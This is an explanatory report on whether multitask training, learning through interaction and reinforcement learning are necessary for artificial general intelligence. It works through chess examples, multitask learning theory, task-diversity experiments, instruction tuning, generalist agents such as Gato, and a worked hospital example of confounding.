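# Are Multitask Learning, Interaction and Reinforcement Learning Necessary for Artificial General Intelligence?

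## What are the three proposed ingredients, and what would make one necessary?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human, including tasks outside its training. Most attempts to build one use deep learning, which fits large neural networks to data. Some researchers hold that deep learning alone will not produce AGI, and that a system must also train on many tasks, learn from the consequences of its own actions, and improve through reward. These three ingredients often appear together, but they are separable. "Necessary" can also mean several different things, some of which make the claim almost trivially true or false.

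A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program feeds it an input, compares the output with a target and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Language models begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. This produces a base model. Developers usually follow with supervised fine-tuning, further training on examples of the output they want, such as good answers to questions. In both stages the data exist beforehand, and the model's outputs don't affect what it is trained on next. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on agents that learn by acting, described machine learning as typically passive in this way.

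### One chess learner, several ways to learn

A network that receives a chess position and assigns a probability to each legal move is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action. Its environment is whatever it acts on and gets observations from, in this case the board and an opponent.

The network can learn from records of masters' games. For each recorded position, training makes the move the master chose more probable. This is imitation learning, and it works much like pretraining, with moves in place of words.

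The learner can also play its own games while a master names, after every move, the move a master would have made. The target is still a correct move, but the positions now come from the learner's own play. If the learner loses its queen early, it is shown how to play on without one, which records of master games rarely cover.

A program can also learn chess by playing games and getting only a number for the result at the end of each. Over many games, it has to work out which of its moves helped it win. This is reinforcement learning (RL): changing a policy so that it earns more reward, where the reward scores behaviour without showing the correct action. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess this way by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit AlphaZero with new strategies that changed how people play.

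The mathematics shows how close these methods are. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to move $a$ in position $s$. To copy a master's move $a^*$, a training step shifts the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s),$$

which makes that move more likely next time. The simplest RL rule shifts them in the direction

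$$R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $a$ is the move the learner itself played and $R$ is the result of the game, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Moves from won games become more likely and moves from lost games less so. Two things have changed between the formulas. One is whose play supplied the positions and moves, and the other is whether the signal names the right move or merely scores the one that somebody played. Either can change without the other:

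| | The signal names the right move | The signal is only the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Other people's games** | Imitation of game records | RL on a fixed log of past games |
| **The learner's own games** | Correction by a watching master | RL by playing |

So a learner can interact without reward, as it does with the watching master, and it can also learn from reward without interacting. Suppose that 1,000 recorded games reach the same position. White pushed a pawn in 600 of them and won 300, and moved a knight in the other 400 and won 260. A pure imitator will push the pawn six times in ten, because that is what people did. A learner that uses the results will prefer the knight, which won 65% of the time against 50% for the pawn. That preference may be mistaken, since the stronger players may have happened to like the knight move. The learner has learned from reward without playing a game,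 but the records don't show how a bishop sacrifice that nobody tried would have turned out.

Multitask learning means training one model on many tasks so that what it learns on one can help with others. It can be combined with any of the four methods in the table, each of which can be used for chess alone or for chess, Go, bridge and arithmetic together. A machine that keeps a separate network for each game does many tasks but no multitask learning, because the networks don't share what they learn. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) made a related criticism of a well-known system that used one architecture for a set of Atari games but learned each game separately. They wanted a learner whose later skills build on its earlier ones.

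### Where the terms stretch

Neither "interaction-level learning" nor "interactive learning" has a settled meaning. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) starts from an old division in psychology between observational, imitation and interactive learning, then reserves "interactive learning system" for a group of models that all learn from one another. In *INTERACT* (2024), the interactive learner is a student model that questions a teacher model about a topic and then takes a quiz. In this report, both phrases mean learning from data that depend on the learner's own actions. Learning with a master watching qualifies, because the data would have been different if the learner had behaved differently, but learning from a shelf of game records does not.

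Definitions of RL vary more, and the choice of definition can decide the argument. Precup (2022), in *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, gives the textbook definition, in which an agent learns by interacting with an unknown environment. It tries actions, observes what happens and maximises long-term return, without needing a teacher. Interaction is part of RL under this definition, so proving RL necessary would also prove interaction necessary, and learning from a fixed log of other people's games would not count as RL.

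Silver and Sutton broaden the term in another way. They define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, and the adaptation "may happen by any means". It can happen through changes to the weights or through in-context learning, which is adapting to information in the current input while the weights stay the same. For example, a language model with frozen weights might write a program, run it, read the error message and write a better one. By their definition, this is RL. A narrower definition requires reward to drive weight updates, so by that definition a model could work this way without any RL.

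The claim "AGI needs RL" therefore comes in at least two strengths. With the wide definition, it means roughly that a general system must be able to learn from its mistakes, which few people would deny. With the narrow one, it means that a general system needs a particular kind of training, which could easily be false. Establishing the wide claim doesn't establish the narrow one. A decade ago, Mikolov and colleagues remarked that RL's general definition would cover their own proposal, even though the proposal relied on language and teaching far more than standard RL work did.

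Even the narrow definition has a borderline case. If $R$ in the formula above is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the learner copies the moves from games that ended in a win and ignores the rest. The update looks like imitation, but it counts as RL here because the result of the game determines what the learner copies. Anyone who says that a model managed without RL needs to say how they classify this case. From here on, "RL" alone has the narrow meaning of a reward-driven change to the weights, whether the games come from a log or from the learner's own play.

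### Four senses of "necessary"

An ingredient could be necessary for general intelligence in four senses. General intelligence might be impossible without it, or possible only with an infeasible amount of resources. The ingredient might also be needed in the process that produces the learner or its data, or when the finished system is used. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

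An ingredient is necessary in principle if no system could be general without it. One possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, even if nobody could build it. Mikolov and colleagues describe one such system, a look-up table that stores every training example. Given infinitely many examples, it would seem to learn any regularity, and nobody could tell it from a machine that had grasped the rule, but it would have to be infinitely large. A table for a board game would be finite but could still be far too large to build. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions by Precup's count, and the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A table of perfect Go moves would nevertheless play perfect Go without any practice or reward.

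A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. If a network that learned chess over millions of games is copied onto a new computer, the copy plays exactly as well, though it has never played a game. The network's weights are just numbers, so a random process could in principle have produced them without training. Most definitions of AGI, including the one at the top of this section, concern what a system can do. Under such definitions, no training method is necessary in principle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's framework for testing AI against human cognitive abilities, also focuses on what a system can accomplish and is neutral about the mechanism. An ingredient is necessary in principle only if the definition already includes it. *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* (2023), for example, defines the goal of AGI as maximising a reward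 in an environment that the system can interact with, which makes interaction and reward necessary by definition.

The serious disagreement is about whether an ingredient is necessary in practice, meaning that nobody could build a general system without it using the data, computing power and time they could realistically obtain. Mikolov and colleagues make this type of argument against memorisation. They argue that as tasks get harder, the resources a memorising system needs grow exponentially, so only a learner that generalises can keep up. A counterexample has to be a real, general system trained without the ingredient and within those practical limits.

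The absence of such a system is weaker evidence than it seems. If RL made a general system ten times cheaper to build, every laboratory would use it, and the historical record would look the same as if RL were indispensable. A successful system that used all three ingredients would also be weak evidence. It would show that they suffice when combined with everything else its builders did, but it would give little evidence about whether the builders could have left one out. Testing that requires experiments that remove one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, which are expensive at the largest scales. What counts as feasible also changes over time, since a method that is too expensive this year may be affordable in three years.

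An ingredient is necessary upstream if someone, not necessarily the learner, must have supplied it. The chess imitator never loses a game in training, but it copies the moves of masters who have lost many. A language model reads the results of experiments that people carried out. A model may also train on another model's outputs (distillation), and that teacher model may owe its skill to RL. Refuting an upstream claim would require a general system whose training data did not depend on anyone's interaction, or on anyone's reward. This is nearly impossible for a system that learns from human text, because the people who wrote the text learned by acting. Chess provides something like a counterexample in a narrow domain. Programs have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces by reasoning backwards from the final positions under the rules, with no human games to copy.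 But this method relies on a short list of known rules, which the world at large lacks.

It is thus easy to grant that interaction is necessary upstream, but that tells a builder little about how much a learner can learn second hand. Small experiments on this question give mixed results. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) compares models trained on records of interactions with models trained only on records of an expert. The interaction records were clearly better when the task was to recover from a situation the expert would never have got into. When the task was to avoid bad situations in the first place, they helped only if expert behaviour made up 5% or less of the comparison data.

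*INTERACT* found less support for learning from second-hand experience. A weaker student model was given transcripts of a stronger student's conversations with a teacher, but it did not reach comparable performance. The paper concluded that passive exposure could not replace active questioning. Relevant conversations did help, however. In a separate test, replacing GPT-4o mini's own conversations with ones about an unrelated concept cut its quiz score on academic papers from 78.5 to 47.3. Both studies concern narrow tasks, and neither comes close to testing general ability.

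The remaining sense is that an ingredient is necessary in use, meaning that the finished system must keep doing it after its developers have released it. An assistant that searches files and runs programs interacts with an environment all the time, and nobody doubts that it must. The dispute is over whether it also has to learn from what happens, and if so, whether that learning has to change its weights. A system with frozen weights that could still do most intellectual tasks, including new ones that take weeks to learn, would refute the claim that the weights must keep changing. A system that could do all this without even in-context learning would refute the broader claim that it must learn in some way.

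In this sense too, what counts as necessary depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. Burnell and colleagues stay neutral about mechanism, but their list of abilities that an AGI should have includes learning from rewards and punishments, learning by watching others and learning through practice. They add that robust, adaptive behaviour calls for systems that can learn and retain new skills over time, whereas many current systems learn only in training or in context. This is consistent with their neutrality, because a system could be able to learn from reward without having been trained by reward. A model might in principle acquire that ability purely by predicting text about people who tried something, failed and did better. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, go further and follow the AI researcher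 François Chollet in defining intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills quickly from little experience. That definition makes learning in use necessary, but it doesn't require the learning to be driven by reward.

Three ingredients and four senses make twelve claims, before anyone has chosen a definition of RL.

### Early statements of the claim

Mikolov and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research and the University of Trento, combined all three ingredients in a 2015 plan. Their Learner operates in a small, text-only world, where a scripted Teacher sets it tasks and gives rewards of +1 or −1, and an Environment responds to its commands ("I move", "I look"). The tasks begin with repeating single characters and progress to finding an apple and then to bringing home one apple and two bananas, so that each skill becomes part of later ones. Mikolov and colleagues rejected a static set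 of labelled examples as the source of training data. Their reasons mostly concern efficiency, such as learning from few examples and reusing old skills, so their claim is about what makes training feasible. They did not test the design in an experiment, and they had no concrete proposal for the learning machine itself. They expected the Learner to benefit from large amounts of text only after it had learned to read through interaction. Language models have since been trained in the opposite order, with text first and interaction afterwards.

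Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made the narrower claim that there are three road blocks to AGI: massive multitask learning with a single joint model, algorithms that can update their own objectives as they continue to learn, and a learnable combination of fuzzy and symbolic reasoning. A forum post by s.arman (2019), *Three road blocks to solve for artifical general intelligence*, reports his list, which includes neither interaction nor reward.

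In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, a lecture on training one model for ten language tasks, Socher (2019) called multitask learning, the first ingredient, a blocker for general language systems. He also said that no single unsupervised task could solve everything. His own results at that point gave joint training only modest support. After much tuning, the joint model scored 616.8 in total, compared with 618.2 for a set of separate single-task models. The same slides list language modelling, the task used in pretraining, as one of three equivalent "supertasks" for language. If other tasks can be recast as predicting text, the distinction between training on one task and training on many is less clear than his answer suggests.

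Interaction was one of five open questions behind much of the disagreement among 25 experts interviewed in 2019 and early 2020, before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. The experts came from machine learning, computer science, philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and mathematics, and together they named 40 limitations of deep learning. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) took up all five questions again. Four concern abstraction, generalisation, causal models and planning. The question about interaction was whether deep learning will "support and require learning by intervening in a real environment". Deep learning does support such learning, as AlphaZero had already shown for a simulated environment. The interview question left open whether deep learning requires it, and whether the learner has to be the one who intervenes.

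## Does general ability require training on many tasks?

Socher's ten-task model gave little support to his claim that general language systems depend on multitask learning, but ten tasks may have been too few. Whether training on one task improves performance on another depends on what the tasks have in common, how many there are and how large the network is. Whether general ability requires training on many tasks also depends on what counts as a task, because a model trained only to predict text may be learning thousands of them.

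### How one task helps another

A neural network's hidden layers, which sit between its input and its output, compute intermediate quantities called features. A network that steers a car from a camera image might have a feature that tracks the left edge of the road. If the network is trained only on the correct steering angle, it has to learn from one number per image that road edges matter. If it is also trained to output the edges' positions from the same hidden layer, it learns edge features directly, and the steering output can use them too.

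*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) compared a network trained on nine tasks with networks trained on one task each, using simulated road images reduced to a single line of 32 pixels. The multitask network predicted the steering direction and eight other properties of the scene, such as the number of lanes and the position of each road edge. Its steering error was 15.9% below that of the best single-task network and 27.7% below the single-task average. On pictures from a robot's camera, multitask training cut the error in locating doorknobs by 23.5% and in telling single doors from double doors by 31.4%.

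The gains were uneven, and the error for the brightness of the road's centre line didn't change. The shared network also had more to learn from, since it received up to nine numbers about each image where a steering network received one. For the door pictures, people had to mark the extra positions with a mouse. Caruana ran a control that ruled out the possibility that extra outputs help regardless of their content, so the benefit came from the information in them. Likewise, a network that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk can learn better features by predicting certain lab results during training. It can't take those results as inputs, because doctors don't yet have them when they decide whether to admit the patient.

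### What sharing saves

Baxter (2019), in *Learning Model Bias*, a mid-1990s paper that reached the web much later, worked out how much sharing can save. Suppose that *n* tasks use the same hidden layers and that each task has an output network of its own. To do well on average across the tasks, the learner needs this many examples of each:

$$m = O\!\left(a + \frac{b}{n}\right)$$

The *O* means "at most, up to a constant factor". The number *a* is how many examples are needed to learn the part specific to one task when the shared features are already in place, and *b* is how many extra examples are needed to learn the shared features. In a network, *a* grows roughly with the number of weights in one output network, and *b* with the number of weights in the shared layers. A task learned alone needs *a* + *b* examples. Tasks learned together split *b* between them, because every example of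 every task helps to train the shared layers.

With *a* = 100 and *b* = 10,000, and ignoring the constant factor, the costs are:

| Tasks (*n*) | Examples per task, learned together | Total, learned together | Total, learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 110,000 | 10,100,000 |

With 100 tasks, each needs about 2% of the examples it would need alone. With 1,000 tasks, each needs only 90 fewer examples than with 100, because *a* sets a minimum of 100 per task. The total still rises with *n*, so by this arithmetic someone who cares about a single task, and can get 10,100 examples of it, has no reason to collect examples of others. Training on many tasks helps a learner that has to do many things or will meet new ones. Once the shared features are good enough, a new task from the same family needs only about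 *a* examples, here 100 instead of 10,100. Baxter's proof requires a very large number of training tasks before this holds, roughly in proportion to the number of shared weights. That is a worst-case figure, and Baxter expected fewer tasks to be enough in practice.

A small experiment shows why a single task is not enough to produce features that transfer. Baxter trained networks on strings of ten binary digits, with target functions that depended only on how many ones a string contained. A network trained on 131 examples of one function learned it perfectly, but its features didn't separate strings with two, three and four ones, because the function gave the same output for all three. A network trained on 13 functions, with 31 examples of each, learned features that separated strings with different numbers of ones.

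All of this assumes that the tasks share structure. If the two values are swapped, so that *a* is 10,000 and *b* is 100, learning 100 tasks together takes 10,001 examples per task instead of 10,100, a saving of 1%. Baxter's bound never predicts that learning tasks together will do harm, because it assumes that one set of features can serve every task. Where that is false, training on the tasks together can make performance on each of them worse, which researchers call negative transfer. At each training step, a shared weight changes by the sum of the updates from all the tasks. If one task's update would raise the weight by 3 and another's would lower it by 3, the weight doesn't change and neither task improves.

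A large enough network can avoid interference between tasks by keeping separate features for each, but then the tasks share nothing. A small network may not have room for separate features. Baxter's fuller account, *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), warns that treating too many tasks as related can hurt, and that it isn't always clear whether a task belongs with the others.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

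Baxter's new tasks still require training, but a general system often has to learn a new task in context, from just a few examples. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) tests how that ability depends on the number of training tasks, using a setting simple enough that the best possible answers can be calculated.

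The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, only on a pool of *M* tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The model saw a sequence of up to 16 examples, each made of eight random numbers *x* and a target *y* = *w*·*x* plus some noise, and had to predict each target from the examples before it. The researchers varied *M* but always trained on 128 million sequences, with fresh examples in each. They then tested the model on tasks outside the pool.

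There are two ideal strategies to compare it with. A memoriser treats the pool as the only tasks that exist. It checks how well each known list explains the examples so far, and uses a weighted average:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, instead allows for any list at all and fits one to the examples:

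$$\hat{w} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect the inputs and targets seen so far, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose *w* is a single number, the pool contains only *w* = 2 and *w* = 5, and the new task has *w* = 3. After ten examples with *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, the memoriser puts almost all its weight on 2, and more examples increase that weight. Ridge regression gives 2.93 and gets closer to 3 with every example.

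With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer matched the memoriser, doing excellently on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The switch was clearest when the researchers added training data without adding tasks. The extra data made the transformer more like the memoriser below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the transformer also solved new tasks about as well as any method could.

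This result is strange because the memoriser always has the lower training error. The transformer generalised only because it did not reach the lowest possible training error.

The threshold rose to about 2<sup>15</sup> for lists of 16 numbers and 2<sup>16</sup> for lists of 32. This increase is roughly proportional to the length of the list, while the number of possible tasks grows exponentially. If anything similar holds elsewhere, training on a feasible number of tasks could prepare a model for more tasks than it could ever be trained on. The threshold also depended on model size. It was between 2<sup>11</sup> and 2<sup>12</sup> for a smaller transformer, and adding layers or width raised it. Presumably a larger network can memorise more tasks, so it needs more of them before it stops memorising.

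Later work found that generalisation can also be temporary. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. With few processes, the network memorised them. With an intermediate number, it first learned a general method, then replaced it with memorised answers if training continued. With enough processes, it kept the general method, apparently because it could not store them all. They located one of the two thresholds between these outcomes and found evidence for the other.

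*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports the same fading in three other settings and explains it as a trade-off. Memorising gives lower training error but requires a more complex solution as the number of tasks grows, and networks tend to find simple solutions first. The time before memorisation took over grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

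The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number, since a million tasks can be near-copies of one another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on tasks that were each a direction in ten-dimensional space, using only directions within a set angle of a fixed one. When that angle was up to about 120°, the transformers did well only on directions inside the training region. At larger angles, they did well on all directions, even those nearly opposite the fixed one. With noisy data, this change happened at about 135°. The team also varied the angle and the number of tasks together in 480 further models, and both mattered. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow region could handle new tasks only from that region.

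The transformers extrapolated to quite distant tasks, but few such tasks were left outside the training region. A region that reaches out to 120° from a given direction covers two thirds of the range of angles, but in ten dimensions it contains about 94% of all directions, because most directions are close to perpendicular to the given one.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* that a simplified one-layer transformer trained on diverse tasks can solve any task that combines the directions found in training, including combinations absent from training, but can't go beyond those directions. For example, if every training task depends only on the first two of three inputs, the model can handle any new weighting of those two but will fail on a task that uses the third. The proof also shows that diverse tasks with a common core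 speed up learning. A full transformer can fail even when its training tasks cover all the directions. The narrowest region that Goddard and colleagues tried, 15° around the fixed direction, contains tasks that span all ten dimensions, yet the model trained on it still failed outside that region.

These numbers don't apply to language. A task in these experiments is a short list of numbers or a table of probabilities, and Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks and count them. The result most relevant to general ability is that more data and more diverse data can have opposite effects. Below the threshold, training on more examples of the same tasks made the model worse at new ones.

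### Does anyone have to supply the tasks?

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, starts from the problem that a language model might need too many tasks for people to write one by one. The two most ambitious previous multitask projects in language, one of them Socher's, had trained on 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and an objective. Learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise, so if each pair counts as one example, multitask learning might need as many pairs.

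"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, proposed learning tasks from examples that already occur in text. Learning one task means estimating *p*(output | input). A general system has to estimate *p*(output | input, task), and a few words, such as "translate to French", can specify the task. A web page that gives an English sentence and then its French version is therefore a training example for translation, even though nobody labelled it as one. GPT-2's training data include a remark by someone who hates the word "perfume" and finds the French version, "parfum", somewhat better. A model that correctly predicts "parfum" there has translated a word.

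In principle, a model that perfectly predicted text containing tasks and their answers would do those tasks perfectly, because it would have to predict the answers too. But Radford and colleagues found in early trials that learning this way was much slower than learning from labelled tasks. They compensated with scale, training GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on about 8 million web documents. On a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples.

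GPT-2 had no scripted teacher like the one Mikolov and colleagues planned. It got many of its exercises by accident, from text that people wrote for other people, though how accidental they were is debatable. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson et al., 2021) points out that many websites are just lists of trivia questions with answers, so a model trained on them gets ordinary supervised training in question answering, whether or not anyone planned it.

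Two projects from 2021 tested what training on explicit tasks adds after pretraining. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google, 2021) fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights on 62 datasets rewritten as instructions. It sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and tested the resulting model, FLAN, only on types left out of its fine-tuning. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. Sanh and colleagues used a similar method to train T0, which has 11 billion weights and is about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types left out of T0's fine-tuning.

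Both teams also varied the number of tasks. FLAN's average score on unseen task types rose as Wei and colleagues increased the number of task types in training from one to seven, with no sign of levelling off, although adding sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. When Sanh and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, the median score rose at each step on all five datasets in the comparison.

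The benefit had conditions, and the teams disagreed about one of them, model size. In Google's tests, the same fine-tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity, which would be negative transfer. But Sanh and colleagues saw gains in a model with only 3 billion weights. They attributed the difference to a different form of pretraining and more varied wording in their instructions, but neither team tested those explanations directly.

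Training on explicit tasks probably created less new ability than the scores suggest. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, most of which looked like ordinary text with the end missing. The large gains came on tasks that look unlike ordinary text and that people naturally phrase as instructions. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on the same datasets with the instructions removed, scores on unseen types of task were much lower. Much of what the models learned seems to have been how to recognise a request and use abilities they already had.

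FLAN and T0 are obsolete, but instruction tuning has become a standard stage of training. Developers now rely more on open-ended requests, many of them written by other models, than on academic datasets converted into instructions, and they usually follow this stage with RL.

### One network for many environments

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tried explicit multitask training on a wider range of tasks. They trained Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks. It played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. They turned everything (words, pixels, button presses, joint movements) into one long sequence of symbols and trained the network to predict the text and actions in it.

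Gato scored more than half as high as an expert system on over 450 of the 604 tasks, but its breadth came with lower quality. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari beat human scores on 44. The single-task RL agents that produced the Atari training data also remained better than Gato. Gato needed further fine-tuning to adapt to tasks outside its training, because transformers at the time couldn't fit enough examples into their input. The survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that Gato usually adapted better than specialist models, but did worse than one of them on the Atari game Boxing.

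Gato was trained by imitation and is sometimes put forward as a general agent built without RL, but RL agents generated most of its game data, so it still depended on RL. Reed and colleagues also found it effective to keep only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's score, which resembles copying only won games, the borderline case of RL. *RoboCat* (2023), a follow-up for robot arms, covered 253 tasks and began to generate its own training data. After fine-tuning on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task, the agent practised it, and the results were added to the training set for the next version.

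Other DeepMind teams generated tasks instead of collecting them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a program that builds three-dimensional worlds and sets games in them. Agents trained there by RL on hundreds of thousands of games could make some progress in games held out of training, such as hide and seek. AdA, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), trained in a larger version of the same world. It worked out unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as quickly as human players, without changing its weights. It adapted better when its training tasks were more varied, much as we would expect from the regression experiments. But neither agent could do anything outside XLand, whose millions of tasks are all built from the same kinds of objects and rules.

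Language models have since replaced all of these as the main route to general agents. Developers start with a broadly pretrained model and teach it to act through text, code and software tools. In robotics, they now usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it to output movements. The breadth comes from pretraining, and the training on actions can be much narrower.

### Does practice in one domain carry over?

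Much of the RL in current language models uses verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests. Mathematics and programming have many tasks that can be checked this way, but most other areas of life don't. If training on mathematics made a model better at everything, RL in that one domain might be enough. Otherwise, developers would need RL environments for every kind of work.

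*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) supports a position in between. It compared more than 20 public models that had extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other areas. Because the models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled test, training one base model only on mathematical data. The version trained by RL improved in other domains too, whereas supervised fine-tuning often damaged general abilities. Limited transfer may therefore result partly from the training method, not only from the narrow subject.

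Cheng, Hao and colleagues assembled about 92,000 problems from six domains for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily with RL on other domains, while performance on logic puzzles, simulation problems and questions about tables improved meaningfully only with training on the same kind of problem. The team attributes this to the first three domains being common in pretraining data and the rest being rare. That explanation fits other evidence that RL needs some earlier exposure to a context. If it is right, practice in one domain can bring out skills that broad pretraining has already prepared in others, but can't make up for what the pretraining lacked.

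### Variety as the limit under any learning rule

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that the variety of the training data limits how general a model can be, whether it learns by supervision or by RL. A supervised learner can't be expected to model things that differ greatly from its dataset. An RL agent chooses its own actions, but only inside a simulator whose designers fixed in advance what can happen. For example, an agent in a chess program will never encounter bridge, however long it explores. Their running example is a digital assistant, which would soon fall behind new products, events and changes in language if it were trained only once, on a fixed set of conversations or in a fixed simulation.

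They conclude that increasingly general intelligence arises if and only if a system keeps looking for new challenges at the edge of its abilities. The "only if" depends largely on their definition of general intelligence as a system that goes on becoming more general without end, which no fixed dataset could produce. But an AGI, as this report defines it, needs its abilities only at one point in time, and a fixed dataset might be broad enough to produce them. Still, they make the important point that replacing supervision with RL doesn't by itself make the training data any broader.

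Some AI safety researchers have suggested that a lack of suitable training environments could be the main obstacle to AGI. People once regarded chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft as marks of intelligence, but a system trained on any one of them could do little else. Training improves performance on the tasks it includes, and it cannot directly reward success on tasks it leaves out. Perhaps general reasoning develops only in a few special environments, and training on many ordinary ones would not produce it.

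The obvious reply is that progress hasn't usually stalled for want of environments. Nobody failed to master Go because they lacked a program that knew the rules, and many game collections stayed unsolved for years after their release. What held researchers back was algorithms and computing power. But that reply concerns progress on particular games, and a perfect Go player would still not be general. Language models are better evidence against the worry. Text that nobody designed as a training environment, plus a simple prediction objective, produced far more general systems than any game did, so environments that push towards generality can't be all that rare. (It is a separate claim that one reward in one sufficiently rich environment would do.)

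The case for training on broad data is much stronger than the case for any particular multitask method. GPT-2 was trained with a single objective and no list of tasks. Pretraining on varied text is multitask learning if the term means training one network on data that contain many tasks with common structure, and every broadly capable language model has been trained this way. If the term means training on tasks that designers have separated and labelled, the evidence is that it helps a model follow instructions and fills in domains that ordinary text covers thinly, but these benefits don't make it necessary for general ability.

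Even the need for broad training data has not been tested directly at scale. A direct test would require training a large model on as much text from one narrow field as current models get from all fields combined, and no single field has produced that much text.

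## Can a learner that only observes find out what its actions would cause?

Broad training data can still mislead a learner about the effects of its own actions. The data record what people did, and people's reasons for acting may also have affected the outcomes.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. The doctors gave a new drug to 100 of the mild cases and 400 of the severe ones:

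| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mildly ill** | 90 of 100 recovered (90%) | 320 of 400 recovered (80%) |
| **Severely ill** | 160 of 400 recovered (40%) | 30 of 100 recovered (30%) |
| **All patients** | 250 of 500 recovered (50%) | 350 of 500 recovered (70%) |

In each group, the drug raised the recovery rate by ten percentage points. But over all patients, those who took it recovered less often, because doctors gave it mainly to severely ill patients, who were less likely to recover anyway. If the hospital had tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, the treated and untreated patients would have been equally ill on average, and about 65% of the treated would have recovered, against 55% of the untreated. Severity is a confounder because it influences both who gets the drug and who recovers.

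Write *x* for taking the drug, *y* for recovering and *z* for how ill the patient is. Someone who watches the hospital and predicts recoveries estimates

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x),$$

which for the drug is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. Someone who is deciding whether to give the drug needs

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z),$$

which is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. The expression *do*(*x*) stands for an intervention, in which somebody sets *x* from outside. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) defines this as removing every influence that normally determines *x*. In the hospital, that means severity no longer affects who gets the drug.

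### What observation leaves open

The hospital's records contain every number in the formula for *do*(*x*), so a learner can work out the drug's effect without treating anybody. But it has to know that severity is the only confounder.

Without the severity column, the records show only that 250 of 500 treated patients recovered and 350 of 500 untreated ones did. Those figures fit both the original hospital, where the drug helps, and a hospital where doctors assigned the drug by coin toss and it cuts recovery from 70% to 50%. A million more such records wouldn't make it possible to distinguish the two hospitals. A network could predict the records of both perfectly and still have no basis for recommending the drug or warning against it.

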